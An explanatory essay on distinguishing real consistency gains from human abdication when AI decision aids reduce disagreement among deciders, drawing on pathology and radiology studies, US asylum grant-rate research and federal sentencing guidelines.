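# Telling consistency gains from abdication when AI reduces variation among human deciders

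## What are consistency gains and abdication, and why can they look alike?

Courts, benefit offices, hospitals and insurers rely on people to decide individual cases, and two people often decide the same case differently. Many of these institutions now use decision aids, partly to narrow such differences. A decision aid (or simply "the tool") is anything that gives a person a score, a recommendation or a draft answer and leaves the decision to them. The decider is the person who makes that decision, such as a judge, a caseworker, an annotator or a reviewer of AI output. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends algorithms to government agencies partly for consistency, and his *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022) is subtitled "No Noise and (Potentially) Less Bias". *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), in The Regulatory Review, describes the hoped-for result as fewer errors and less unpredictable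 variability. If deciders agree more once they have a tool, they may be judging better, or they may have stopped judging and begun to follow the tool.

In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) asked eight pathologists in French hospitals to grade 115 slides of tissue from the larynx on a four-step scale from harmless to invasive cancer. Each pathologist graded every slide twice, at least two weeks apart, once alone and once with an AI tool that displayed its own grade, a confidence score and a heatmap of the regions behind the grade. Alone, the pathologists disagreed a good deal. Their average pairwise agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.616, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With the tool, it rose to 0.736.

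The tool may have drawn each pathologist's attention to features that some of them would have missed or weighed oddly, which removed arbitrary differences between them. That would be a consistency gain. Or they may have copied the grade on the screen, which would be abdication. People who copy the same answer agree perfectly, even if the answer is wrong. A kappa of 0.736 could result from either, and the study contains some evidence for each.

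### Noise and bias

Much of the vocabulary for disagreement comes from *Noise* (2021), a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Sunstein and Olivier Sibony. Noise is unwanted variation in judgements of the same case. Bias, in the statistical sense, is the average error, whether or not prejudice causes it. Sibony and Sunstein illustrate the difference in a summary of the book with two teams of five shooters. The biased team's shots land in a tight cluster below and to the left of the bullseye, while the noisy team's shots scatter all over the target, centred roughly on the bullseye but all missing it.

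Anyone can measure the scatter from the back of the target, without knowing where the bullseye is. Measuring bias requires a reference standard, which is the set of answers that the scorers treat as correct. For the larynx slides, two specialists set that standard by grading each slide without seeing the other's grade, then meeting to settle their disagreements. Agreement is often easier to measure than correctness, which partly explains why organisations use agreement figures to judge whether a tool has helped.

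The book's best-known example comes from an insurance company, where about fifty underwriters, the specialists who set premiums, each priced the same realistic cases. In a talk reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), Kahneman measures their disagreement by picking two underwriters at random and dividing the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. The median was 55%. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), the company's claims adjusters differed by 43% on identical claims, while 828 senior executives from a range of industries, asked how much expert judgements vary, gave a median guess of 10%. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem noise* illustrates the 55% with two underwriters' quotes of $9,500 and $16,700, which differ by $7,200 and average $13,100. The two quotes don't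 cancel out, because if the right price lies somewhere between them, the low one wins business at a loss and the high one sends a customer to a competitor.

Now suppose the insurer gives every underwriter a recommended premium and the median difference falls from 55% to 5%. A customer's premium then depends much less on which underwriter handles the case, which is worth something in itself. But if the software recommends premiums 30% too low for some class of firm and the underwriters accept them, all fifty will underprice that class, where before some would have got it right. These are correlated errors, meaning that several deciders make them on the same cases, here because they all follow one tool.

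### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Noise comes in three kinds, and a tool can affect each one differently. The table shows invented prison sentences, in years, for the same three case files.

| | Burglary | Fraud | Assault | Average | How it differs from the top row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A, in March | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 | |
| Judge B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | Level noise: two years milder on every file |
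| Judge C | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 | Pattern noise: same average, opposite ranking |
| Judge A again, in September | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | Occasion noise: same judge, same files, different answers |

Level noise is the difference between deciders in average severity or leniency. Pattern noise is the difference between deciders in which cases they treat as more serious, whatever their average severity. Occasion noise is the difference between one decider's judgements of the same case at different times, for example because the decider is tired or in a hurry. The book's full scheme counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise and calls the lasting remainder "stable pattern noise", as Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*. Sibony and Sunstein's simpler summary lists the three side by side.

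A court administrator who compares yearly averages will spot Judge B but never notice Judge C, even though the burglar gets four years from A and eight from C. Sibony and Sunstein think pattern noise is in many cases the largest of the three, and they trace it to individuals' values, preferences and tastes, which makes it hard to combat.

An algorithm seems to cure all three at once. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, an interview with Kahneman and Sibony, Sibony points out that a machine has no moods and gives the same judgement every time unless someone changes the algorithm. He worries, though, that it may introduce a bias of its own. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the book in the Michigan Law Review, goes further and objects to calling machine learning "noiseless" when the system derives its rules from examples rather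 than from a programmer. Even a noiseless tool makes decisions noiseless only to the extent that the deciders follow it.

### Some variation is warranted

Variation counts as noise only if it is unwanted. In the McKinsey interview, Sibony gives the example of two doctors who give a patient different diagnoses. At least one of them is wrong, and nobody wants that difference. Many official decisions aren't like this.

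Deciders may disagree because they have different facts. Private information means relevant facts that the decider can see and the tool cannot. For example, two caseworkers might review the same benefit file, which records a large deposit in the applicant's bank account. One has spoken to the applicant and knows that the money was a relative's and was only passing through the account to pay for a funeral. She approves the claim and her colleague refuses it. To someone who sees only the file, this looks like noise, but the caseworkers disagree because one knows something the other doesn't.

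The law may also leave officials a real choice. If a statute lets them either refuse a licence or grant it with conditions, two officials can read the same facts the same way, choose differently, and both act lawfully. It's fair to ask whether the public should have to accept that, but the answer depends on how much discretion officials should have, which counting disagreements can't settle.

*Shutting Out Noise*, a review of the book, argues that Kahneman and his co-authors define noise as unwanted from the outset and so skip the question of what makes a difference unwanted. When lenient judges differ from average ones, why do the lenient ones count as noisy? The review also observes that if some judges are harsher towards defendants of colour, that harshness would show up as stable pattern noise. So would a judge's well-founded sense that a certain kind of fraud does more damage than it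 seems to. Because prejudice and insight are counted the same way, someone has to look at the judges' reasons to tell them apart.

A consistency gain is a drop in variation that comes from removing arbitrary differences between deciders, not warranted ones. If the caseworker who made the phone call now refuses the application because the tool recommends refusal, the two caseworkers agree and the agreement figure goes up, but the applicant loses money that the rules entitle them to.

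On subjective tasks, it can be hard to tell which differences were arbitrary. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), five annotators labelled quotations, some of them with suggestions from a language model. All five agreed 8% of the time without help and 38% of the time when the interface had already highlighted the model's labels. Nobody can check these labels against a right answer, as one can with a diagnosis from a tissue slide. The paper suggests that the way an interface presents the model's labels affects how readily people accept them, and that effect does not obviously improve anyone's judgement.

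### Abdication and its neighbours

Abdication means following the tool's output whether or not the evidence available to the decider shows it to be wrong. It is hard to see because it depends on what the decider would have done if the evidence had contradicted the tool. If one caseworker accepts 200 correct recommendations in a week without opening a file, and her colleague reads all 200 files and agrees with the tool each time, their records will be identical. The difference would show only in a case where the file plainly contradicted the tool.

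People can converge like this without software. In the McKinsey interview, Sibony imagines three colleagues who each forecast inflation. Their numbers will differ widely if they write them down separately, but if the boss speaks first, the others move towards the boss's number and keep part of their disagreement to themselves. He says this suppresses a company's ability to recognise its noise without necessarily improving its judgements. A recommendation that appears on screen before the decider has formed a view is much like the boss speaking first.

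Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output too readily. It is the related term with the longest history, mostly in research on aviation and healthcare. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that divides the resulting errors into commission errors, which are acting on wrong advice, and omission errors, which are missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both in an experiment with software that warns of prescribing mistakes. Correct alerts cut errors by 58.8%, and incorrect alerting raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to flag a real mistake, participants missed 28.7% more mistakes than they did with no software at all. Omission errors are easy to overlook because, when the tool flags nothing, an auditor has no recommendation to compare with the decision.

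Automation bias comes in degrees and varies with circumstances. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people working on an annotation task corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. Abdication is the extreme, where contrary evidence no longer changes the decision. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use a related term, "cognitive surrender", for adopting AI outputs with minimal scrutiny. Abdication doesn't require minimal scrutiny, because a decider can examine an output closely, see that the evidence contradicts it, and still defer to it.

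Research on human-AI decisions mostly discusses reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "over-reliance" for accepting incorrect advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice, and warns that the rate at which people agree with an AI is a poor measure of how its advice influenced them. Over-reliance overlaps with abdication but isn't the same thing. A radiologist who studies a scan, finds nothing that contradicts the tool, and accepts its wrong answer has over-relied in this sense, but hasn't abdicated. The caseworker with 200 unopened files has abdicated, although she hasn't yet made an error.

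An override is a final decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. It may reflect information only the decider has, or it may reintroduce noise that the tool had removed, so overrides don't prove that the decider is paying attention. A decider who never overrides might simply have a very good tool. A seeded error, a deliberately wrong output shown to deciders to see whether they catch it, gives more direct evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions from a fake AI, 12 of them wrong. Even very experienced readers, who rated about 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, rated only 45.5% correctly when it was wrong.

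### Both at once

A group of deciders can improve on average with a tool and still accept errors from it that they would have avoided alone. That is roughly what happened with the larynx slides. With the tool, the pathologists caught 88.8% of invasive cancers, up from 82.7%. They departed from the tool's grade in 32% of cases, so they were not merely copying it, and about three in ten of those departures corrected a mistake. They also corrected all three lesions that the tool wrongly classified as cancer, although it had reported high confidence in two of them.

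But in 19 of the 312 assisted readings of cancer slides, both the tool and the pathologist missed the cancer. Those 19 readings came from only six slides, and the tool had marked its confidence as low on all six. In five of the readings, spread over four slides, the pathologist had found the cancer when working alone. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues report that less experienced pathologists followed the tool to a harmless or nearly harmless grade, while specialists who also missed the cancer chose a more serious one. Five readings is very few, and people who grade a difficult slide twice sometimes change their minds even without a tool (this is called occasion noise). Still, each of those slides held enough evidence for the same pathologist to find the cancer in an unassisted reading at least two weeks apart from the assisted one.

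The balance looks better in a study of X-rays from children with brittle bones. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025) had seven radiologists read 336 images, first alone and then with a commercial tool. When radiologists changed their verdict on an image between the two rounds, 74.6% of the changes brought them into line with the tool, and 82.8% of those changes towards the tool led to a correct answer. Accuracy per examination rose from 83.4% to 90.7%, though practice may account for part of the gain because the unaided reading always came first. The tool alone scored 74.8%, so the radiologists can't have copied it wholesale, or their accuracy would have fallen. They used it mainly to drop false alarms. Still, they missed slightly more individual fractures with the tool, about 47 of 206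 against 41, and on one X-ray where the tool had marked nothing, some of them withdrew fractures they had correctly marked before.

So an organisation that brings in a tool needs to measure whether decisions improved, judged against the best available reference standard. It also needs to measure whether the human still adds a check, meaning that the final decision departs from the tool's when the tool is wrong and the decider has the evidence to know it. A good result on one measure is little evidence of a good result on the other. If the tool is more accurate than the people, copying it will raise accuracy but remove the check, which some would call a sensible trade. The insurer's underwriters could copy a good tool for years, and their prices would be sound and vary little. If the tool then began to misprice a new kind of customer, the underwriters would still agree with one another, so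 the agreement figures would not reveal the errors.

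## How much do human deciders differ on like cases?

Kahneman's insurer could give the same file to fifty underwriters and compare their prices. A court usually can't do this, because only one judge hears each case and nobody finds out what another judge would have decided. Researchers have instead compared judges using asylum cases in the United States, where clerks assign cases more or less at random and the government records who decided each one.

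An asylum seeker has to show a well-founded fear of persecution at home, on grounds such as religion or political opinion. People who come forward on their own first see an asylum officer at one of eight regional offices. If the officer isn't persuaded and the applicant has no other right to stay, an immigration judge hears the claim afresh. Applicants often have little evidence beyond their own account, so the outcome depends heavily on whether the decider believes them.

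### How random assignment measures disparity

Suppose a clerk randomly divides 2,000 applications between two judges in the same court, so each judge gets roughly the same mix of strong and weak ones. If Judge A then grants 60% and Judge B grants 35%, the difference must come from the judges. The 25-point gap is an estimate of how much an applicant's chances would improve, on average, if the clerk moved the file from B to A. The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a nonprofit that obtains court records through freedom-of-information requests, has published such comparisons since 2006. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* likens the method to a drug trial in which the judges take the place of the drugs.

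The logic holds only within one court, because applicants file near where they live and people from one country tend to settle in the same places. A judge in San Francisco and a judge in New York therefore see different mixes of claims. As TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) points out, a higher denial rate in one city may mean that the court there heard fewer valid claims.

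The other difficulty is that luck alone can produce a large gap in grant rates between judges who would decide every case identically. If twenty such judges would grant 40% of cases in the long run but each hears only 25, some will happen to get more strong cases than others, and the gap between the highest and lowest grant rates will typically be about 37 percentage points. With 100 cases each, the gap will be about 18 points, and with 1,000 it will be about 6.

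Statisticians can estimate how much of the variation between judges is due to chance and subtract it. The variance of the judges' observed grant rates is roughly the true variance plus the variance due to chance, which for a judge with grant rate *p* and *n* cases is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Suppose the observed rates average 40% and have a standard deviation of 10 points. Subtracting the chance variance leaves a true standard deviation of nearly 9 points if each judge heard 100 cases, but only 2 points if each heard 25. Most asylum studies use a cruder method, leaving out deciders with few cases, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it.

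### "Refugee Roulette"

The best-known study of this kind, *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007), collected decisions from all four levels of the asylum system.

| Who decided | Decisions | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 884 asylum officers | 133,000 | Seven years |
| 225 immigration judges | 140,000 | Four and a half years |
| Board of Immigration Appeals | 126,000 | Six years |
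| Federal courts of appeals | 4,215 | 2004 and 2005 |

The data on the officers and the immigration judges are the most useful here, because the Board kept no figures on its individual members' decisions and the appeals data mainly compare courts. To avoid comparing officers who saw very different applicants, Ramji-Nogales and colleagues included only applicants from eleven countries from which many people win asylum, and they compared each officer with others in the same office. They called an officer an outlier if the officer's grant rate was more than 50% above or below the office average. If an office averaged 30%, an officer with a grant rate between 15% and 45% was not an outlier.

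Among the 527 officers who had decided at least fifty of these cases, the share of outliers ranged from 2% in the most consistent office to 51% in the least. Part of that gap arises because the normal band is wider in offices that grant more claims. The most consistent office granted 62% of claims and had a band of 31% to 93%, while the least consistent granted 26% and had a band of 13% to 39%. But band width can't explain the gap between two other offices, which had nearly the same average grant rates, 35% and 38%, but outlier shares of 6% and 35%.

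The mix of nationalities doesn't explain the differences either. In the least consistent office, officers' grant rates for Chinese applicants alone ranged from 0% to 68%, with an average of 15%, and 31 of 52 officers were outliers. One officer decided 273 Chinese claims and granted none. If that officer's true grant rate had been 15%, the chance of granting none would have been less than one in a billion billion. Luck probably explains some of the other outliers, because Ramji-Nogales and colleagues included officers with as few as 25 Chinese cases. An officer with 25 cases and a true grant rate of 15% would fall outside the normal band about a quarter of the time. Grant rates varied this much even though a supervisor reviewed every decision before it went out.

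The immigration judges differed just as much. In Los Angeles, one judge granted asylum to 9% of 117 Chinese applicants and another to 81% of 118. With caseloads that size, luck would typically move the difference by four or five points, but the actual difference was 72 points. Colombians in Miami had a 5% chance of asylum with one judge and an 88% chance with another. In New York, two judges in the same suite of offices granted 5% and 96% of Albanian claims.

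### Later figures from the GAO and TRAC

A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied the same question with statistical controls. Its report, *U.S. Asylum System* (2008), covers more than 198,000 decisions made between October 1994 and April 2007 by 19 courts, on applicants of 20 nationalities. GAO compared judges within each court after adjusting for the applicant's nationality, the period, whether the applicant had a lawyer or dependents, and whether they had filed within a year of arriving. In 14 of the 19 courts, applicants who had come forward on their own were at least four times as likely to win before the judge most inclined to grant asylum as before the judge least inclined. The same was true in 13 of the 19 courts for people who applied only after the government had begun proceedings to remove them.

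"Four times as likely" can mislead because the underlying figures are odds ratios. The odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, and they grow much faster than the chance itself. In Arlington, Virginia, judges' grant rates ranged from 19% to 61%. The highest rate was about three times the lowest, but the adjusted odds ratio was nearly six. In New York, the rates ranged from 3% to 93%, and the odds ratio was 420.

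Comparing the most generous judge with the least generous also makes big courts look less consistent, since a court with many judges is more likely to include an unusual one. The GAO compared 38 judges in New York and only three in Denver, where the odds ratio was 1.57. But the New York result doesn't depend on one or two unusual judges, because the odds ratio between the third most generous judge there and the third least generous was 35.

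The auditors couldn't adjust for the merits of each claim, because judges don't record everything that leads them to believe or disbelieve an applicant. If cases were assigned at random, their merits should be similar across judges, but GAO says only that cases were "reportedly" assigned largely at random. As a rough check, the unadjusted New York rates of 3% and 93% give an odds ratio of about 430, very close to the adjusted 420. If clerks had been steering certain kinds of applicants to certain judges, adjusting for nationality and legal representation would probably have changed the figure more.

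The gaps between judges narrowed for a while after 2006, when the Attorney General ordered reforms and the courts' managers stepped up training, mentoring and supervision. Over the six years to 2016, they widened again by an average of 27% in the sixteen courts that TRAC followed. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reports that individual judges' grant rates over the six years to August 2025 ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York. Some courts are much more uniform. In the 2024 figures, the denial rates of Seattle's eight judges were all within about 17 percentage points of one another.

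Those six-year ranges probably overstate how much judges differ at any one time, because grant rates fell across the whole system. Judges granted more than half of asylum claims in the earlier part of the Biden presidency. By June 2026, they were granting 5.5%, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). A judge who retired in 2022 and one who started in 2025 would have had very different grant rates even with the same temperament. Over two fiscal years, 279 judges were fired or resigned, equal to about 38% of those in post at the start. But denial rates also rose among judges who stayed. Of the 130 who decided asylum cases throughout 2021 to 2026, three-quarters denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, by an average of 33 points.

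### Equal grant rates can hide disagreement

All these studies compare averages, which reveal level noise but can miss pattern noise completely. Suppose two judges each decide the same 100 applications. Fifty applicants have solid documents but give vague testimony, and the other fifty give vivid testimony but have no documents. The table shows three ways the two judges could each grant exactly 50.

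| How the judges decide | Both grant | Both refuse | They disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rely on documents | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Both flip coins (typical result) | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| One relies on documents, the other on testimony | 0 | 0 | 100 |

In a comparison of grant rates, all three pairs of judges look perfectly consistent.

The officers' data contain a real case like this. In one regional office, only about one officer in eleven was an outlier on the eleven nationalities combined. On Indian applicants alone, 15 of 39 officers were outliers, with grant rates from 3% to 88%. So officers who looked alike overall treated Indian claims very differently. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues suggest that they may have disagreed about how much persecution there was in India, or about how many Indian applicants were lying.

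How much disagreement could a set of grant rates conceal? The legal scholar Joshua Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, set out to establish what records of decisions can and cannot reveal. For two judges who grant shares *p* and *q* of the same cases, the range is easy to work out:

- They disagree least when the stricter judge's grants all fall among the cases that the more generous judge also grants. The disagreement is then just the difference between *p* and *q*.
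- They disagree most when their grants overlap as little as possible. The disagreement is then *p* + *q*, or 2 − *p* − *q* if that is smaller.

Two judges at 50% could therefore disagree on anything from none of their cases to all of them.

Fischman tests the formula on two Supreme Court justices, who vote on the same cases, so their disagreements can be counted directly. Between 2000 and 2009, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62%. From those rates alone, they could have disagreed on anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases. They actually disagreed on 41%, with Ginsburg taking the liberal side in 37% of all cases and Thomas in 4%. Comparing their averages hides pattern noise because it subtracts the 4 from the 37, whereas the true rate of disagreement is their sum.

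Fischman studied 2,593 asylum claims by Chinese applicants in New York in 2003. Keeping to one court, one nationality and one year avoids most of the shifts that blur TRAC's ranges. He also counted claims that applicants had abandoned or withdrawn, which many studies drop. Applicants were more likely to give up when they drew a strict judge, so dropping those claims would probably make strict judges look more generous than they are. Among judges with at least fifty cases, grant rates ranged from 2% to 89%. If the clerk had reassigned a random claim from one randomly chosen judge to another, the outcome would have changed between 28.8% and 51.7% of the time. Allowing for sampling error reduces the lower figure to 26.6%.

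The true figure would be at the bottom of that range only if the disagreement were pure level noise, with judges all ranking the claims in the same order and differing only in how strong a claim had to be to be granted. Any disagreement above that minimum would come from pattern noise or occasion noise, and grant rates can't show how much of it there is.

The same data also give a minimum error rate, because judges with very different grant rates can't all be granting the right share. If each of the New York claims had one legally correct answer, the judges got at least 20% of them wrong. If the law left a fifth of the claims open, they still got at least 10% wrong. They could have made no mistakes only if the law left at least 84% of the claims open. Fewer mistakes can also mean more disagreement. Fischman imagines a court whose two judges decide every case wrongly, in the same way. If a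 third judge joins and gets every case right, the court becomes less consistent and more accurate.

### What to measure before a tool arrives

The most useful baseline is a set of cases that several deciders judge independently before they have the tool. Researchers can then count the disagreements directly, whatever the deciders' average rates. Each decider should also judge some of the cases twice, weeks apart and without the tool, to measure occasion noise. The study of larynx slides did not include this second unaided reading.

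A weakness of such exercises is that the judges only read a summary. They hear no advocates and write no opinions, and their decisions don't send anyone home to danger. Fischman thinks it is more credible to have several judges write separate recommendations on a real case before they discuss it.

When people can't be given the same cases to judge, the fallback is to assign cases randomly and use large caseloads. About 100 cases per decider are enough to estimate a grant rate near 50% to within 10 points either way, and about 400 to estimate it within 5. Even then, the baseline is a range. If the New York judges had received a tool and all begun granting exactly half their cases, the least possible disagreement would have fallen from 29% to zero, but the most possible would still have been about half. Actual disagreement could therefore have disappeared or increased. Fischman warns that ranges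 from before and after a reform will typically overlap like this. Splitting the cases by nationality or type of claim sometimes narrows the ranges.

A baseline can also go out of date. Two judges who each grant 5.5% of claims, the national rate in June 2026, can disagree on at most 11% of them, because they refuse nearly everyone. A court that introduced a decision aid in 2024 would probably have seen its judges agree far more two years later and might well have credited the software. To guard against that mistake, some randomly chosen deciders have to keep working without the tool over the same period.

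## What did sentencing guidelines do to differences between judges?

Federal sentencing guidelines in the United States were binding on judges from 1987 until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory. In many courthouses, clerks assigned cases at random in both periods, so researchers could compare judges in each, as others have done with asylum judges.

Before 1987 a federal judge could choose any sentence within wide legal limits, often zero to twenty years, and appeal courts rarely interfered. In a 1974 study, fifty judges read identical reports on the same offenders and proposed sentences. For one offender, the proposals ran from three years in prison to twenty years plus a $65,000 fine. Some of the spread arose because judges guessed differently about how early the parole board would release people. Congress responded with the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which created a commission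 to write the Federal Sentencing Guidelines.

The Guidelines work as a grid. The judge scores the offence on a scale of 43 levels, starting from a base score (4 for trespass, 32 for kidnapping) and adjusting it for facts such as the use of a gun. The judge also places the offender's criminal record in one of six categories. The box where the level and category meet gives a sentencing range in months, and the top of the range exceeds the bottom by 25% or six months, whichever is greater. While the Guidelines were binding, a judge could leave the range only for limited reasons. The judge had to state those reasons on the record, and an appeal court could reject them. This left the judge so little to decide that the grid was more a rule than a decision aid until 2005, when it stopped being binding.

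### Before and after 1987

Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, analysed 77,201 cases from 26 court offices between 1981 and 1993. To check that cases were assigned to judges at random, they tested whether judges in the same office had received similar mixes of drug, fraud and violent cases, and they interviewed court clerks. In some districts, clerks drew judges' names from a deck of cards, sometimes after shuffling it in the dark. Acquittals and dismissals counted as sentences of zero months, because clerks assign cases before anyone knows who will be convicted.

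Chance accounted for much of the raw difference between judges. When Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned the 1986–87 sentences to imaginary judges, those judges differed about four-fifths as much as the real ones. They therefore used a statistical model to separate the real differences from chance. The model estimated that the average sentences of two typical judges in the same office differed by 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87 and by 11%, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93. The gap shrank less in months than in percentage terms because the average sentence rose from 29 months to 35.

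The size of the drop depends on the years compared. Among judges who served both before and after the guidelines took effect, the later gap was between 8% and 13%. The most cautious comparison, which excludes 1988 as a transition year, shows a fall from about 17% to 13%, and chance alone could produce a drop that small.

The Guidelines also may not have caused the whole drop in differences between judges. The biggest drop came in cases filed in 1988 and 1989, but judges sentenced only about half of those under the Guidelines, which didn't apply to older crimes and faced a constitutional challenge until 1989. Congress had introduced mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes in 1986, and Anderson and colleagues suspect that these contributed substantially. But mandatory minimums also limit judges' choices, so either way a binding rule brought the judges closer together.

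Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999), two of whom worked for the Sentencing Commission, also relied on random assignment in *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, and credited the Guidelines with "modest but meaningful success". As Yang (2013) summarises their results in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, the judge's identity accounted for 2.32% of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.24% in 1994–95. Both figures are small because sentences vary mainly with the crime, but even a small share can mean extra months in prison for a particular defendant. Differences between judges did not shrink for some types of case and shrank only in some cities for others, and regional differences in drug-trafficking sentences seem to have grown.

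Other researchers found less improvement, or none. Anderson and colleagues cite a study by Joel Waldfogel in which the gap between judges widened in two of three districts, and one by Abigail Payne in which it narrowed in all three districts for drug crimes but in only one for property crimes. *Do sentencing guidelines result in lower inter-judge disparity?* (Bourreau-Dubois, Doriat-Duban and colleagues, 2021) includes a literature review that adds a study by Lacasse and Payne, in which the judge's share of the variation rose from 4% to between 5% and 13%. Anderson's team used a larger sample and stricter checks. Of the 13 districts that Waldfogel, Payne and Hofer's team had used, only three met the Anderson team's standard for random assignment.

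The result most favourable to the Guidelines came from the GAO, which reported in 1992 that sentences had become less varied in 57 of 58 groups of similar cases. But the auditors had grouped the old cases by the scores that the Guidelines would have given them. Judges in 1985 had never seen those scores and weighed drug quantities and criminal roles differently, so their sentences within each group were bound to look more varied. Hofer and colleagues warn that this way of matching cases may "stack the deck". An organisation would make the same mistake if it sorted its past cases by a new tool's categories and then treated closer agreement within each category as evidence that the tool had made deciders more consistent.

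Like the asylum studies, sentencing studies based on random assignment compare judges' averages, so they can miss pattern noise. Hofer and colleagues call the gap in averages the "tip of the iceberg". The grid probably reduced pattern noise too, since it fixed how much each fact should count, but comparing averages can't confirm that.

### After Booker

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the binding Guidelines violated the right to a jury trial because they required judges to increase sentences based on facts no jury had found. The Court made the grid advisory, though judges must still calculate the range and consider it. In *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, both decided in December 2007, the Court told appeal courts to defer more to judges who leave the range and allowed judges to leave it because they disagree with the Commission's policy.

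Yang (2014) linked almost 400,000 defendants to their judges and found that differences between judges had doubled since the Guidelines became advisory. The 2013 working paper of the same title uses 270,334 randomly assigned cases and divides the years into four legal periods. The table gives the standard deviation between judges in the same courthouse. In the first row, for example, a judge harsher than about five-sixths of colleagues gave sentences 2.6 months longer than the courthouse average.

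| Period | Status of the Guidelines | Prison sentences (months) | Same, without mandatory-minimum cases (months) | Rate of going below the range without a prosecutor's request (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to April 2003 | Binding | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| May 2003 to January 2005 | Binding, with stricter appeals | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| January 2005 to November 2007 | Advisory | 4.7 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
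| December 2007 to September 2009 | Advisory, with more lenient appeals | 5.3 | 3.3 | 7.4 |

If judges' averages follow a bell curve, the typical gap between two judges grew from about 3 months to about 6. (These figures aren't comparable with the 3.9 months for 1988–93, because Yang counted only defendants who went to prison.)

About half of that growth came before *Booker*, just after Congress had tightened the rules. In cases without a mandatory minimum, judges differed no more at the end of the decade than they had just before the decision. So the doubling of differences in sentence length depends on using the earliest period as the baseline, and *Booker* can't explain all of it.

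The last column is better evidence, because it counts only the occasions when judges went below the range on their own initiative. On this measure, judges became more alike when Congress tightened appellate review in 2003, less alike when *Booker* made the Guidelines advisory, and less alike still when the Court relaxed appellate review in 2007. *Booker* applied to every federal judge at once, so there is no comparison group, but the differences between judges changed each time the law did, which is hard to explain as coincidence.

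### Compulsion as a third cause

A judge who thinks a sentence is wrong, but imposes it because an appeal court would overturn any other, is acting under compulsion. Compulsion reduces variation between judges even if their judgement hasn't improved and they haven't abdicated it by choosing to defer to someone else. Defendants may still get more consistent sentences, since a rule can remove arbitrary differences.

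Many federal judges seem to have been in this position. In a 1996 survey, 73% of district judges said mandatory guidelines weren't necessary. In 2010, 75% said the advisory system best achieved the purposes of sentencing, and only 3% preferred the old mandatory one.

Many judges' sentences moved apart after 2005, once the law let them, which suggests that the binding rule had limited their differences without bringing them to agree on what crimes deserve. Some of the new variation came from new judges, however. Yang found that judges appointed after *Booker*, who had never sentenced under the binding rule, left the range more often than their longer-serving colleagues. The longer-serving judges may have stayed closer to the range out of habit, or because it is hard to ignore a number they have just calculated.

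The old differences between judges did not fully return when the Guidelines stopped being mandatory. Starr and Rehavi (2013) point out in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* that judges are free to leave the range but usually don't. Some of the agreement therefore continued without compulsion, whether because judges accept the Guidelines, find them convenient or want to avoid criticism.

A tool that is officially advisory can still put some pressure on people to follow it. If a caseworker needs a written justification and a supervisor's signature for every override, she may agree with the tool to avoid the paperwork. For judges, one risk of sentencing outside the guideline range was reversal on appeal. According to Yang, appeal courts reversed 36% of the sentencing decisions they reviewed in 2006 and 26% in 2008, after the Supreme Court had told them to be more deferential. An organisation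 can get some evidence of how much such pressure affects agreement by making overrides easier for a while, or by withdrawing the tool.

### Discretion moved to prosecutors

Under the binding Guidelines, the prosecutor usually settled the charges and the facts, which largely determined the sentence. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a defendant whom one prosecutor would charge with a crime carrying a ten-year minimum, while another would bring charges leading to about five years. Before 1987 a judge could make up for the difference, but under the binding Guidelines the judge mostly couldn't. If the clerk divides both prosecutors' cases evenly among the judges, every judge's average sentence will be the same and the measured gap between judges will be zero, even though the defendant's sentence still depends on which prosecutor handles the case.

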